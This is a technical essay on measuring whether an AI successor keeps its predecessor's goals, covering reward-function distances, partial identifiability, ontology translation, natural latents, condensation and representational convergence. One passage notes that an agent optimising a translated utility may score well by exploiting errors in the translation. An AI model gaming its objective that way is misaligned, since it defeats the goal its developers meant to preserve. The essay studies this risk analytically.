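EPIC comes with a guarantee about behaviour, which also depends on the weights. *Regret* is the value lost, by one goal's standard, when a system follows the best policy for another goal. Gleave and colleagues prove that it is at most 16*K*‖*R*‖*D*/(1 − γ), where *D* is the EPIC distance and ‖*R*‖ is the overall size of the rewards. For every transition, *K* times its weight must be at least the probability that either goal's best policy makes that transition at a given step. If we treat the four states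 as transitions, and one of the best policies always makes carbon-13 diamond, *K* is at least 4 with equal weights and at least 1/0.0055, or about 182, with natural ones. With these minimum values, *K* × *D* is about 1.8 for equal weights and 13 for natural ones. Natural weights therefore make the goals look closest, but give a guarantee about seven times weaker than equal weights do.

Regret also depends on which goal we measure it by, which a symmetric distance can't express. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes a weaker measure, the best-response distance, which measures only how well one goal's top choice scores under the other. The successor's top choice is carbon-12 diamond, which scores the maximum of 1 under the old goal, so nothing is lost by the old standard. But the old goal's top choice might be carbon-13 diamond, which scores 0 under the successor's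 goal.

Gleave and colleagues observed the coverage problem in a simulated maze. They designed a reward function called Mirage that equals the true one except near a remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than reaching the real goal does. With transitions taken from an expert, who never goes near that spot, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005, no more than the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. With random movement it was 0.017. A mixture of expert and random movement reached the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.397. Systems trained on Mirage scored about −30, compared with −5 for systems trained on the true reward, a serious failure that the expert data did not reveal. For reward functions that the researchers had not designed to produce misleading distances, changing the coverage changed the EPIC distance by less than a factor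 of two.

### Transitions that nobody has observed

Canonicalisation pairs states at random, so it needs rewards for moves that may be impossible. This is a problem when the reward function is a trained network. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Training included nothing similar, so the network's output for this move is likely to be arbitrary, and the error spreads to the averages.

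An alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of what actions do to replace most of the random next states in the formula with states that are likely under the model. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained systems better than EPIC did. The drawback is that the distance depends on one account of what is possible. If a designer calculated DARD with the classical model of the diamond maker's predecessor, rewards for fusing helium into carbon would barely affect the comparison, even though the successor can do it.

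Missing data creates a similar problem. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between squares. A robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. If the rewards for the rest are unknown, EPIC's averages are distorted, and DARD is also sensitive to these gaps. The paper adds further averages to the canonicalisation to handle uneven samples better. It tests the resulting distance, SRRD, in settings including grids, the game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was better than the earlier distances at identifying when two inferred reward functions came from the same agent.

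SRRD reduces errors caused by gaps in the data, but it can't recover a reward that nobody has observed. If no sample includes carbon-13 diamond, no formula can establish from the samples alone how the successor values it.

### Distance as a limit on losses

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed to reflect regret. Each one canonicalises the reward functions, divides each by its size and then measures the distance between the results. Canonicalising removes differences due to potential shaping and *S′-redistribution*. As an example of the latter, suppose a press turns carbon into diamond half the time and graphite the other half. One reward function pays 10 for diamond and 0 for graphite, while another pays 5 for either. Pressing has an expected reward of 5 under both, so they rank all policies the same way, and STARC treats them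 as equivalent.

To state what the distance guarantees, let *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) be the values of a policy π under the two goals. Suppose a system switches from π₁ to π₂, which the second goal rates at least as highly. A distance *d* is *sound* if there is a constant *U* such that every switch of this kind satisfies

*J*₁(π₁) − *J*₁(π₂) ≤ *U* · (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) · *d*.

It is *complete* if there is a positive constant *L* such that at least one switch loses *L* · (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) · *d* or more. For example, suppose the worst policy makes no diamond and the best makes 100 kg. If *U* · *d* is 0.1 and *L* · *d* is 0.02, no switch loses more than 10 kg, and at least one loses 2 kg or more.

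Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that it is 0 exactly when two goals rank all policies the same way. They also prove that any two sound and complete distances stay within fixed multiples of each other. Replacing one such distance with another therefore doesn't change which goals count as equivalent, but it may change which of two successors is closer to a predecessor.

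EPIC is not sound in this sense, because its bound depends on the size of the rewards instead of the gap between the best and worst policies. In an environment where actions make little difference, the rewards can be large while that gap is small. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can give a lower limit on regret in every environment. If the next state is always random, for example, all policies do equally well, so regret is zero. STARC avoids this objection because its distances apply to one environment at a time.

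In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. In a larger simulation, the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. Their estimate for two equivalent reward functions was 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimate for an exactly opposite goal was 1.71, and the estimates ranked all the reward functions in the expected order. A developer could use such estimates to decide which of several successors is closest to the old goal, but not to confirm that a successor has kept it exactly.

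EPIC remains in use, for instance in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), but a small EPIC distance doesn't always mean good performance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined reward functions that language models had written for simulated robots. On a set of robot-arm tasks, their EPIC distances from the benchmark's own rewards were about 0.2 to 0.3, against 0.65 for random rewards. Within this range, closer rewards did not lead to better scores. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on a second set. One likely reason is that a robot's score also depends on how easy a reward is to learn from. Designers add shaping to make learning easier, which EPIC ignores by design. The study also took its transitions only from competent policies, and similarly narrow coverage hid the mirage in the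 maze example.

### What behaviour reveals about a goal

Computing these distances requires access to both reward functions. If a system's goal comes from training and nobody can read it, an observer has to infer it from behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that behaviour often only *partially identifies* the reward function, meaning that several reward functions fit the same data, even if the data are unlimited.

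The behaviour of a system that always acts optimally reveals little beyond which actions are best. Someone who watches it go to state A can't tell whether it ranks B above C. The behaviour of a system that makes occasional mistakes reveals more, because it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of such a system, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the value of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the behaviour of such a system determines its reward function up to potential shaping and *S*′-redistribution. All the reward functions that fit the behaviour therefore rank policies the same way, so the STARC distance between them is 0.

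This holds only while actions keep having the same effects. Suppose one reward function assigns 10 to diamond and 0 to graphite, another assigns 0 to diamond and 10 to graphite, and both assign 5 to leaving the carbon alone. With a press that makes diamond half the time, pressing is worth 5 under both, so the two goals produce the same behaviour. If a better press makes diamond 51% of the time, pressing is worth 5.1 under the first and 4.9 under the second, so the two goals now rank all policies in opposite order.

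Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If the effects of actions change, even in one state, then some pair of reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well is at the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions never affect what happens next. This is a worst case, and an observer may have other reasons to prefer one candidate, such as knowing how developers trained the system. But a successor's better tools give its actions new effects, so the predecessor's record alone can't establish which uses of those tools would have served the predecessor's goal.

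### The distance includes the translation

All of these methods assume that the two goals use the same states and actions. Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, explain that if two tasks don't share them, someone has to build functions that map the states and actions of one task to those of the other. This requires knowing how the tasks are related. For a predecessor and successor with different ontologies, the translation map φ supplies the shared states, so the measured distance depends on φ as well as on the goals.

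A wrong map can make identical goals look different. Suppose the third of the diamond maker's four states is clear silicon carbide, and the successor values both kinds of diamond, as its predecessor did, so its goal is (1, 1, 0, 0). If the map φ mistakenly matches silicon carbide to the old concept of diamond and carbon-13 diamond to other matter, the translated old goal is (1, 0, 1, 0). With equal weights, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71, the same as for unrelated goals.

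An error in the map φ can also make different goals look identical. Suppose the successor wants any hard clear crystal, so its goal is (1, 1, 1, 0). The correct translation of the old goal is still (1, 1, 0, 0), at a distance of 0.46. If φ also matches silicon carbide to diamond, the translated goal becomes (1, 1, 1, 0) and the distance falls to 0. A designer might take this as proof that the successor has kept the goal, when the distance is 0 only because φ fails to distinguish the two materials, just as the successor does.

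Even a map that fits well can add to the distance. In de Blanc's corridor, the goal of standing in the second place translates to values of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0 for the five new places. With equal weights, this translated goal is 0.25 away from the goal of a successor that wants to stand only in the new second place. That figure doesn't show how much of the distance comes from a difference in what the two systems want and how much comes from the blurring that the map introduced.

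Visús and colleagues describe measures that compare states from different tasks directly, including bisimulation metrics, which treat two states as similar if they have similar rewards and lead to similar states. These measures could map one model's states to the other's, but comparing goals is partly circular if rewards were used to match the states. In the earlier example of sealed boxes, a method that matches states by reward would pair whichever boxes the successor collects, rattling or silent, with the old model's boxes of diamond, so the two goals would appear to agree whatever the successor's goal was.

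EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, which limits the error that a wrong map can cause. The measured distance differs from the correct one by at most the distance between the wrong and correct translations of the old goal. A designer can therefore translate the old goal with every map that fits the two models about equally well and compare the results. If all the translations are within 0.05 of each other, the choice among these maps changes the measured distance by at most 0.05. For the sealed boxes, the two equally good maps translate the old goal as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are a distance of 1 apart. A successor that collects the rattling boxes either agrees perfectly with its predecessor or is exactly opposed to it, depending on which map is correct, and no measurement of the goals can determine that.

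## When is a concept guaranteed to have a counterpart in another model?

The sealed boxes are impossible to translate because the old model's observations never depend on what is inside them. Most things that people have words for leave evidence in many places. A person can usually tell what the rest of a stone is made of by examining half of it, and roughly how warm a room is by standing in one corner. Wentworth writes in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that everyday abstraction usually means summarising the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and that these summaries can often be short. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the claim that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide variety of minds will form roughly the same ones.

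Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised this reason to doubt that a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. Suppose a machine prints a series of heads and tails. In one model, the machine flips a coin with an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. In another, it draws from an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and after each draw it returns the ball along with a new one of the same kind. Any given series has the same probability under both models, so no amount of data could decide between them, even though the second model contains no coin and no bias.

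*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) argues that concepts seem to converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Trained neural networks also resemble each other internally. The paper gives conditions under which one system can be certain that another has a counterpart of its concept, without knowing anything else about the other system's concepts.

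### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem concerns *latent variables*, quantities that a model posits to explain observations and does not observe directly. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be observations of two parts of the world, such as detailed measurements of two separate regions of a gas. The predecessor explains them with a latent Λ₀ and the successor with a latent Λ₁. (Each can stand for a whole list of variables.) Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions:

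1. *Agreement on observables*: both systems assign the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂. They may disagree about anything else.
2. *Mediation*: each system's latent explains all the dependence between the two observations. Once the latent is known, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂, so *P*(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = *P*(*x*₁ | λ) *P*(*x*₂ | λ).

Under these assumptions, the predecessor can be certain that Λ₀ is a function of Λ₁ if and only if Λ₀ also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone is enough to work out Λ₀. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*.

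The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The temperature is redundant because it can be estimated precisely from any region with enough molecules. It also mediates, because collisions scramble the finer details. Once we know the temperature, the positions and speeds of molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in a distant one. A successor might have no concept of temperature, but if its latents explain why measurements of the two regions are correlated, they must contain enough information to calculate the temperature.

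The proof in the exact case starts by supposing that *R* is redundant, so that *R* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂), and that *M* is any mediator. For a fixed value of *M*, the observations *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. Both equal *R*, so *R* is independent of itself, which is possible only if *R* is constant for that value of *M*. For example, if *R* still had an even chance of being "hot" or "cold", independence would give a 25% chance that the first region indicates "hot" and the second "cold", which redundancy rules out.

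This shows that redundancy is sufficient, because the successor's latent is a mediator. Redundancy is also necessary, because the guarantee must cover every possible successor. One permitted successor uses *X*₁ as its latent, which is a mediator because *X*₁ has no uncertainty left once it is known. Λ₀ must therefore be a function of *X*₁. Another permitted successor uses *X*₂, so Λ₀ must be a function of *X*₂ too. As a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents* pointed out, the theorem has to assume separately that Λ₀ mediates. Otherwise Λ₀ could be a constant, which is a function of everything but useless as a concept.

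Developers can check for redundancy before any successor exists, because they need only the predecessor's model and two observations that they expect any successor to predict equally well. De Blanc's method needs both models. The redundancy check also shows in advance that the sealed boxes are a bad case. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the same check to find out which of their concepts are likely to survive in future theories.

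### Two thousand coin flips

Real concepts are rarely perfectly redundant, so the theorem has an approximate version. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, in bits. The outcome of a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, while an outcome that is 99% certain has about 0.08 bits. Let *r* be the uncertainty about Λ₀ that remains after seeing only the less informative of the two observations, and let *m* be the dependence, in bits, that the successor's latent leaves unexplained. Knowing the successor's latent then leaves at most *m* + 2*r* bits of uncertainty about Λ₀.

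In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times and then flips it another 1,000 times. Every bias is equally likely beforehand. The concept to translate is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines this exactly, and the second nearly always has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. This is roughly because 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so about 6% of coins are too close to fair for the second batch to predict the first majority reliably, and each of those leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty.

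Now suppose the successor's only latent is the coin's bias. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so *m* = 0, and the bias determines the first majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Treating the two redundancy errors separately tightens this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch has no error. A successor with the urn model can calculate the first majority exactly without any concept of bias, because its latent is the contents of the urn after 1,000 draws, which include a count of the heads.

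### From concepts to goals

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has a consequence for utility functions, which they do not discuss. Suppose the predecessor's utility depends on the world only through a natural latent, so that *U* = *u*(Λ₀) for some function *u*. If Λ₀ = *g*(Λ₁), then *U* = *u*(*g*(Λ₁)), so the old goal is a function of the successor's latents and nobody has to choose between several versions of it. The theorem only establishes that *g* exists, so someone still has to find it inside the successor.

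In the approximate case, suppose the successor's latents leave *e* bits of uncertainty about Λ₀, and the successor always guesses the most probable value. Its guess is wrong with probability at most *e*/2. When there are two possible values and the less likely one has probability *q*, the entropy is at least 2*q*, because the entropy curve lies above the straight line from 0 bits at *q* = 0 to 1 bit at *q* = ½. The same inequality holds with more values. If utility lies between 0 and 1, a wrong guess changes it by at most 1, so the translated utility is off by at most *e*/2 on average. For the coin flips, *e* is about 0.12, so the error is at most about 6%. The actual error is lower, because a successor that guesses the first majority from the bias would be wrong about 1.3% of the time.

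The bound is much weaker for finer concepts. Suppose the goal depends on which tenth of the range the proportion of heads falls into, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. The two batches can now disagree at nine boundaries instead of one, which raises the redundancy error to about 0.44 bits. The bound of 2*r*/2 then allows the successor to be wrong 44% of the time. Most of its mistakes would put the coin in a neighbouring tenth, which matters little if neighbouring tenths have similar utilities, but a great deal if the goal rewards only one of them.

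These figures are averages over the distribution that the two systems share, and an agent that pursues a goal may change that distribution. If the agent can choose which coins to flip and picks nearly fair ones, guesses based on the bias will be wrong almost half the time. In the workshop where diamond is the only hard clear crystal, either hardness or clarity alone identifies diamond, so "diamond" is redundant between the two tests. Once a successor starts making silicon carbide, neither test identifies diamond and the guarantee no longer applies. An agent that searches for plans with a high translated utility is especially likely to find such cases, because a plan can score well either by achieving the old goal or by exploiting an error in the translation.

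Another limitation, described by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, is that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't reveal. For example, no sensor in the SmartVault distinguishes the perfect fake from the diamond. It is also unclear whether human values meet the conditions, because they may be less redundant than physical quantities such as temperature.

### Why exact natural latents are rare

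*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) uses two older measures from information theory to show how demanding the conditions are. Gács and Körner (1973) asked how much information two observers can each extract from their own data and be certain that their results match. This is the most information a redundant latent can contain. Wyner (1975) asked how little information a variable can contain and still explain all the dependence between the two sets of data. This is the least information a mediator can contain. An exact natural latent exists only if these two amounts are equal.

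A little noise can eliminate the information that two observers can both extract with certainty, while barely reducing the statistical dependence between their data. Suppose two observers see the same random bit. Both can extract that 1 bit with certainty, and it explains all the dependence between their data. Now suppose that 1% of the time, an independent random bit replaces the second observer's bit. Neither observer can be certain what the other sees, so the amount they can both extract with certainty falls from 1 bit to 0. Their mutual information, which measures the dependence, falls only to 0.955 bits. Real sensors are always noisy, so approximate natural latents are usually the only kind available.

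*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) works out how good an approximate natural latent can be. For a latent that explains all the dependence between two observations, each observer's *remainder* is the information about the latent that only the other observer's data could add. The two remainders add up to the information the latent contains about the observations, minus the information the observations share. For example, if the second observer's bit is a copy of the first's that is flipped 10% of the time, the observations share 0.531 bits, but the simplest latent that explains all their dependence contains 0.873 bits about them. The remainders therefore add up to 0.342 bits, or 0.171 for each observer.

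Quantities with a joint normal distribution have an exact trade-off between explaining the dependence and keeping the remainder small. If the two views are very highly correlated but not identical, no latent can get both errors below about 0.2 bits. A latent that explains all the dependence leaves a remainder of nearly half a bit per observer. The exact bias of a die behaves the same way. If two observers each roll it many times, combining their data halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information however long the runs are.

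The majority outcome of 1,000 coin flips avoids this problem because it is coarse and discards the fine details of the bias, which the two batches can't both determine. It doesn't explain all the dependence between the batches, so it isn't a good natural latent, but the proof that a goal transfers uses only the redundancy of the old concept and the mediation of the new latents. A designer who wants a goal to survive would therefore do better to state it in broad categories with few borderline cases than in exact quantities.

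Some approximate natural latents are partly random even when the observations are fixed. It is still unknown whether each of these can be replaced by a deterministic one with a similar error. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that this is always possible, but the proof had a fatal flaw.

### When the successor predicts better

The assumption that the two models agree on observables is the most likely to fail, because developers usually hope a successor will predict better. Before chemists knew that water was H₂O, nobody would have predicted that an electric current splits it into two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen. Most people would say the concept of water survived this discovery, even though the old and new theories make different predictions about it.

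The two systems need to agree only about the two chosen observations, which partly resolves this difficulty. Someone from 1700 and a modern chemist would make much the same predictions about how two glasses of liquid from one jug will taste, freeze and put out a fire. If tests like these are enough to identify water, a goal about water can carry over even though they disagree about electrolysis. The difficulty remains when the successor also predicts the chosen observations better. We might then hope that a small difference in predictions would cause only a small difference in concepts.

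*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that this hope fails under the theory's usual measure of difference, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose someone sends a million random bits through a channel. The predecessor is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, but allows a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance (about one in a quadrillion) that the output is unrelated to the input. The successor has these probabilities reversed. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits. But the predecessor's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while the successor needs no latent, because leaving it out adds an error of only about a billionth of a bit. A goal that depends on the message therefore has no counterpart in the successor's latents.

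Some commenters thought a reasonable agent should behave this way. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can completely change how neuroscientists model the brain, so a small amount of evidence may justify a large change in concepts. The two systems also disagree strongly in the everyday sense, since each expects an outcome that the other considers almost impossible. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* points out that such systems could settle their differences by experiment. This would help if both systems can still learn, but it would not help developers who want to carry over the goal of an earlier system that is no longer running.

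One proposal for repairing the theory is to replace the divergence with a measure that treats the two channel models as far apart, although the divergence connects conveniently with the rest of information theory. Another is to assume a single true distribution and require both systems' latents to be approximately natural over it. A third is to construct latents by *resampling*, which means drawing a new random value for each observation based on the others. In the channel example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the two systems agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the message. A general bound of this kind exists, but it gets weaker as the number of observed variables grows.

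A predecessor could also prepare for a discovery. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* presents a theorem that any latent that is robustly natural over a mixture of distributions is also natural over each one. If the predecessor is unsure which of two theories of water is correct, it could look for a concept of water that is robustly natural over a mixture of the two. That concept would still be natural under whichever theory turned out to be right. This doesn't help with a theory the predecessor has never considered.

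*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* presents the most developed repair, which avoids predictions. Each system looks for the shortest computer program that reproduces the data it has already seen. In the paper's example, a customer in a foreign bar points to another patron's drink, the bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, and the customer gets the drink they expected, though neither has given the other a definition or a long list of examples. The paper's explanation is that both have divided their descriptions of the drinks into a shared part Λ, which describes the type of drink, and a separate part for each glass, which contains its random details. Mediation now means that Λ and all the separate parts together are close to the shortest description of the whole set of drinks. Redundancy means that Λ and the part for any one glass are close to the shortest description of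 that glass alone.

Under these conditions, a short program can calculate the customer's Λ from the bartender's, and vice versa. Its length is at most a constant multiple of ε + ε′ + log *K*(*x*), where ε and ε′ measure how much longer the two descriptions are than the shortest possible, and *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest description of the data. The logarithm is only about 30 when *K*(*x*) is a billion bits.

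In the LessWrong discussion, the reply to the worry about differing predictions was that this version is robust to them, unlike the original theorem. But this version assumes that both systems use the same programming language, share background knowledge and have already divided the scene into individual drinks. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, and a reviewer noted that there was no rigorous example in which such latents exist. The problem of the better successor may also return in another form. If modern chemistry allows a much shorter description of the data about water, the predecessor's description is far from the shortest, so its ε is large and the guarantee is weak.

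### Condensation

A natural latent summarises what several observations all have in common, but a world model contains many concepts, some of which concern only a few of the things it describes. *Condensation*, a theory by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, compares whole systems of concepts.

Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the idea with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks look up the answers in a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor has asked all their questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. Only the total amount of text fetched matters, and the aim is to organise the notebooks so that this is as small as possible for every combination of questions.

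For example, suppose a stone is equally likely to be diamond or glass, which takes 1 bit to record. Each half of the stone also has its own 3 bits of detail, such as the positions of its flaws. One question requires a full description of the left half, and another requires a full description of the right half. Describing one half takes at least 4 bits, and describing both takes at least 7. The table compares three ways of organising the information.

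| Notebooks | Bits fetched for one half | Bits fetched for both halves |
|---|---|---|
| One for each half | 4 | 8 |
| One for the whole stone | 7 | 7 |
| One for the material, and one for the details of each half | 4 | 7 |

Only the third arrangement reaches the minimum for every combination of questions, because it puts the material, a concept that applies to both halves, in its own notebook. Ordinary data compression minimizes only the total length, so the single notebook for the whole stone would be enough.

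In the mathematical version, the questions are random variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and entropy replaces length. The *conditioned score* for a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of all the latents that contribute to any of the answers. Each latent's entropy is conditional on the more general latents, meaning those that contribute to all the same answers and more. This is because the clerk always fetches the more general notebooks too, so a notebook on fluid mechanics doesn't need to repeat what is in one on differential equations. The score is never lower than the joint entropy of the answers, and *perfect condensation* means that the two are equal for every set of questions.

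Two systems that have perfectly condensed the same questions must have matching concepts. For each set of questions, each system has a latent that contributes to exactly those questions. That latent and all the more general latents above it, taken together, are a function of the corresponding latents in the other system. In the example, both systems would have an equivalent of "the material of the stone". If condensation is only approximately perfect, some information may leak into neighbouring concepts, and the theorem limits how much.

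Results from March 2026 show that condensation and natural latents are closely related. Putting a natural latent for a set of observations at the top, and each observation in its own notebook, gives a condensation. In the other direction, combining all the latents of a condensation that contribute to more than one observation gives a weak natural latent, which can be recovered even if any one observation is left out. It is a full natural latent if the observations share no further structure below the top level. The matching theorem for natural latents is therefore a special case of the one for condensation.

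Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) examines what happens when condensation isn't perfect. In one example, each observation is the sum of the rolls of two biased dice from a collection, and each die contributes to many observations. The latents are the dice's biases. With enough observations, many different subsets of them are sufficient to recover each bias, so this is an *almost perfect* condensation. If the latents are also *well separated*, so that no two contribute to nearly the same set of observations, the latents of any two such condensations should match one to one.

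Without that separation, each latent in one system still corresponds to a small group of latents in the other. Suppose a quantity changes at random from day to day. One system summarises its history by the values at the middle and quarter points of the year, while another uses different dates. The two summaries have no dates in common, but each value in one can be estimated fairly well from a few values in the other. A successor would then have to combine several of its own concepts to express an old goal, and the combination might look arbitrary to someone who inspected it.

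In *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, a September talk, Eisenstat (2026) describes a proof that two sets of latents match approximately under certain conditions. It is not yet clear how often real data satisfy such conditions. *Research directions in condensation* gives reasons to doubt that the colours at different points of a visual scene allow almost perfect condensation in many natural cases. For example, a branch is part of the shape of a tree, so some of the same points provide evidence for both "branch" and "tree".

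Perfect condensation can be impossible even in very small examples. Suppose we flip two fair coins and ask whether the first shows heads, whether the second does, and whether they match. Any two answers determine the third, so the three together contain 2 bits. No two answers share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. With a separate notebook for each question, answering all three means reading 3 bits, 1 more than necessary. If we store only the two coins, answering the third question means reading 2 bits to get an answer that contains only 1.

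Demski also considers condensation a poor model of thinking in some respects. It doesn't penalise computation, so a clerk could spend a thousand years working out an answer from a very short notebook. The rule for fetching notebooks also seems artificial. If a clerk could read an index and then choose which notebooks to fetch, the most efficient arrangement would be to write a separate answer for each possible request, with no need for shared concepts. Penalising storage as well as retrieval might bring shared concepts back, but nobody has worked out that version of the theory. A successor with different limits on its memory and computing power might therefore organise its knowledge differently from its predecessor, even if both did so efficiently.

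### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

Both theories begin with something the two systems share, either a pair of observations or a list of questions. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that most of the agreement between systems comes from what they already share. According to *Abstractions are not Natural*, two systems will form the same concepts only if they have similar senses, environments, physical constraints and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and a tarantula won't form the concept "Bulgaria" no matter what it is exposed to. If the hypothesis applies only to systems that are alike in all these ways, it is close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

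The essay uses a simple game to show how goals can affect which concepts a system forms. Two systems can change the colours of the squares on a 6 × 6 board, and both must use short programs, so neither can memorise what to do for every square. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. According to the essay, the first system should form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second should form "edge" and "middle", even though they have the same senses, environment and constraints.

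A defender of the hypothesis replied that systems do need to share an environment, but that differences in senses matter less as systems become more capable. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they found both concepts useful once their science had advanced. Differences in goals and constraints shouldn't matter either, provided they reward general abilities and the system acquires those abilities. On this view, the environment has a definite set of natural abstractions, and a limited system uses only some of them. An agent could do without them by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. The defender accepted that the hypothesis would be false if capable systems with different goals failed to converge.

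Another commenter imagined both systems playing on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, so the first would also need the concepts "edge" and "middle". The theorem gives a similar result for an observer who sees only finished boards, each completed by one of the two systems. Either the top or bottom half of a board is enough to show which system played. Once the observer knows that, neither half gives any more information about the other. Which system played is therefore an exact natural latent, even for an observer who doesn't care about either system's score.

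The commenter also distinguished natural concepts from artificial ones. Different cultures have measured length in metres, yards and cubits, so the metre is not a natural abstraction, but distance may be. Honeybees perform one dance for nearby food and another for food beyond a certain distance, and humans might have no reason to divide distances at the same point. A goal about distance would then be easier to carry over to another model than a goal defined by the point at which bees change their dance.

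The essay's argument is stronger against the natural abstraction hypothesis than against the theorem. The hypothesis is about which concepts systems will form, and the score in a game could well affect that. The theorem requires only that the successor have latents that explain the chosen observations, not that it form the predecessor's concept. But the successor's goals can affect whether it has such latents. In his review of the bar example, a mathematician raised the related objection that agents define categories partly by the features they care about.

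For example, suppose the two observations are whether each half of a stone conducts electricity. Diamond doesn't conduct and graphite does, so "diamond or graphite" is a natural latent for a predecessor that knows the stone is one or the other. A successor with a finer model that distinguishes carbon isotopes can still calculate which one the stone is. If a successor tracks only tonnes of solid carbon, that quantity doesn't explain why the two halves always give the same result. It therefore doesn't satisfy mediation, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a counterpart. Whether a successor learns to distinguish diamond from graphite may depend on whether its training gave it a reason to predict which stones conduct.

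## Do trained AI models arrive at the same concepts?

The theorems about natural latents and condensation give conditions under which a successor must have a counterpart of an old concept, but they don't establish how often trained networks meet those conditions. To find out whether networks form similar concepts in practice, researchers compare the internal activity of separately trained networks.

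A network's *representation* of an input is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it, usually a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers from one layer. Researchers can compare two networks by feeding both the same inputs and checking whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. Comparing the lists number by number is meaningless because they may have different lengths, and even two networks of the same design will use their entries differently if they start training from different random values.

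For example, suppose two very small networks each represent a stone by a single number:

| | Diamond 1 | Diamond 2 | Graphite 1 | Graphite 2 | Glass 1 | Glass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities. We first subtract each network's average from its numbers. The similarity *K*ᵢⱼ of stones *i* and *j* in network A is then the product of their numbers, summed over all entries if the lists are longer, and *L*ᵢⱼ is the same quantity in network B. CKA is

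Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

where each sum covers all pairs of stones. It equals 1 if the two tables of similarities are proportional. With one number per stone it is simply the squared correlation, which is about 0.25 here.

*Mutual nearest neighbours* compares which inputs are close to each other in each network and ignores the exact distances. For each input, we find the *k* closest others in each network and calculate what fraction the two sets share. In both networks, every stone's nearest neighbour is the other stone of the same material, so the score with *k* = 1 is 1. The overall layouts still differ, since A puts graphite between diamond and glass, while B puts diamond between graphite and glass.

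### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's theory that physical objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms. If the hypothesis is correct, an AI system and its successor should share many of their concepts.

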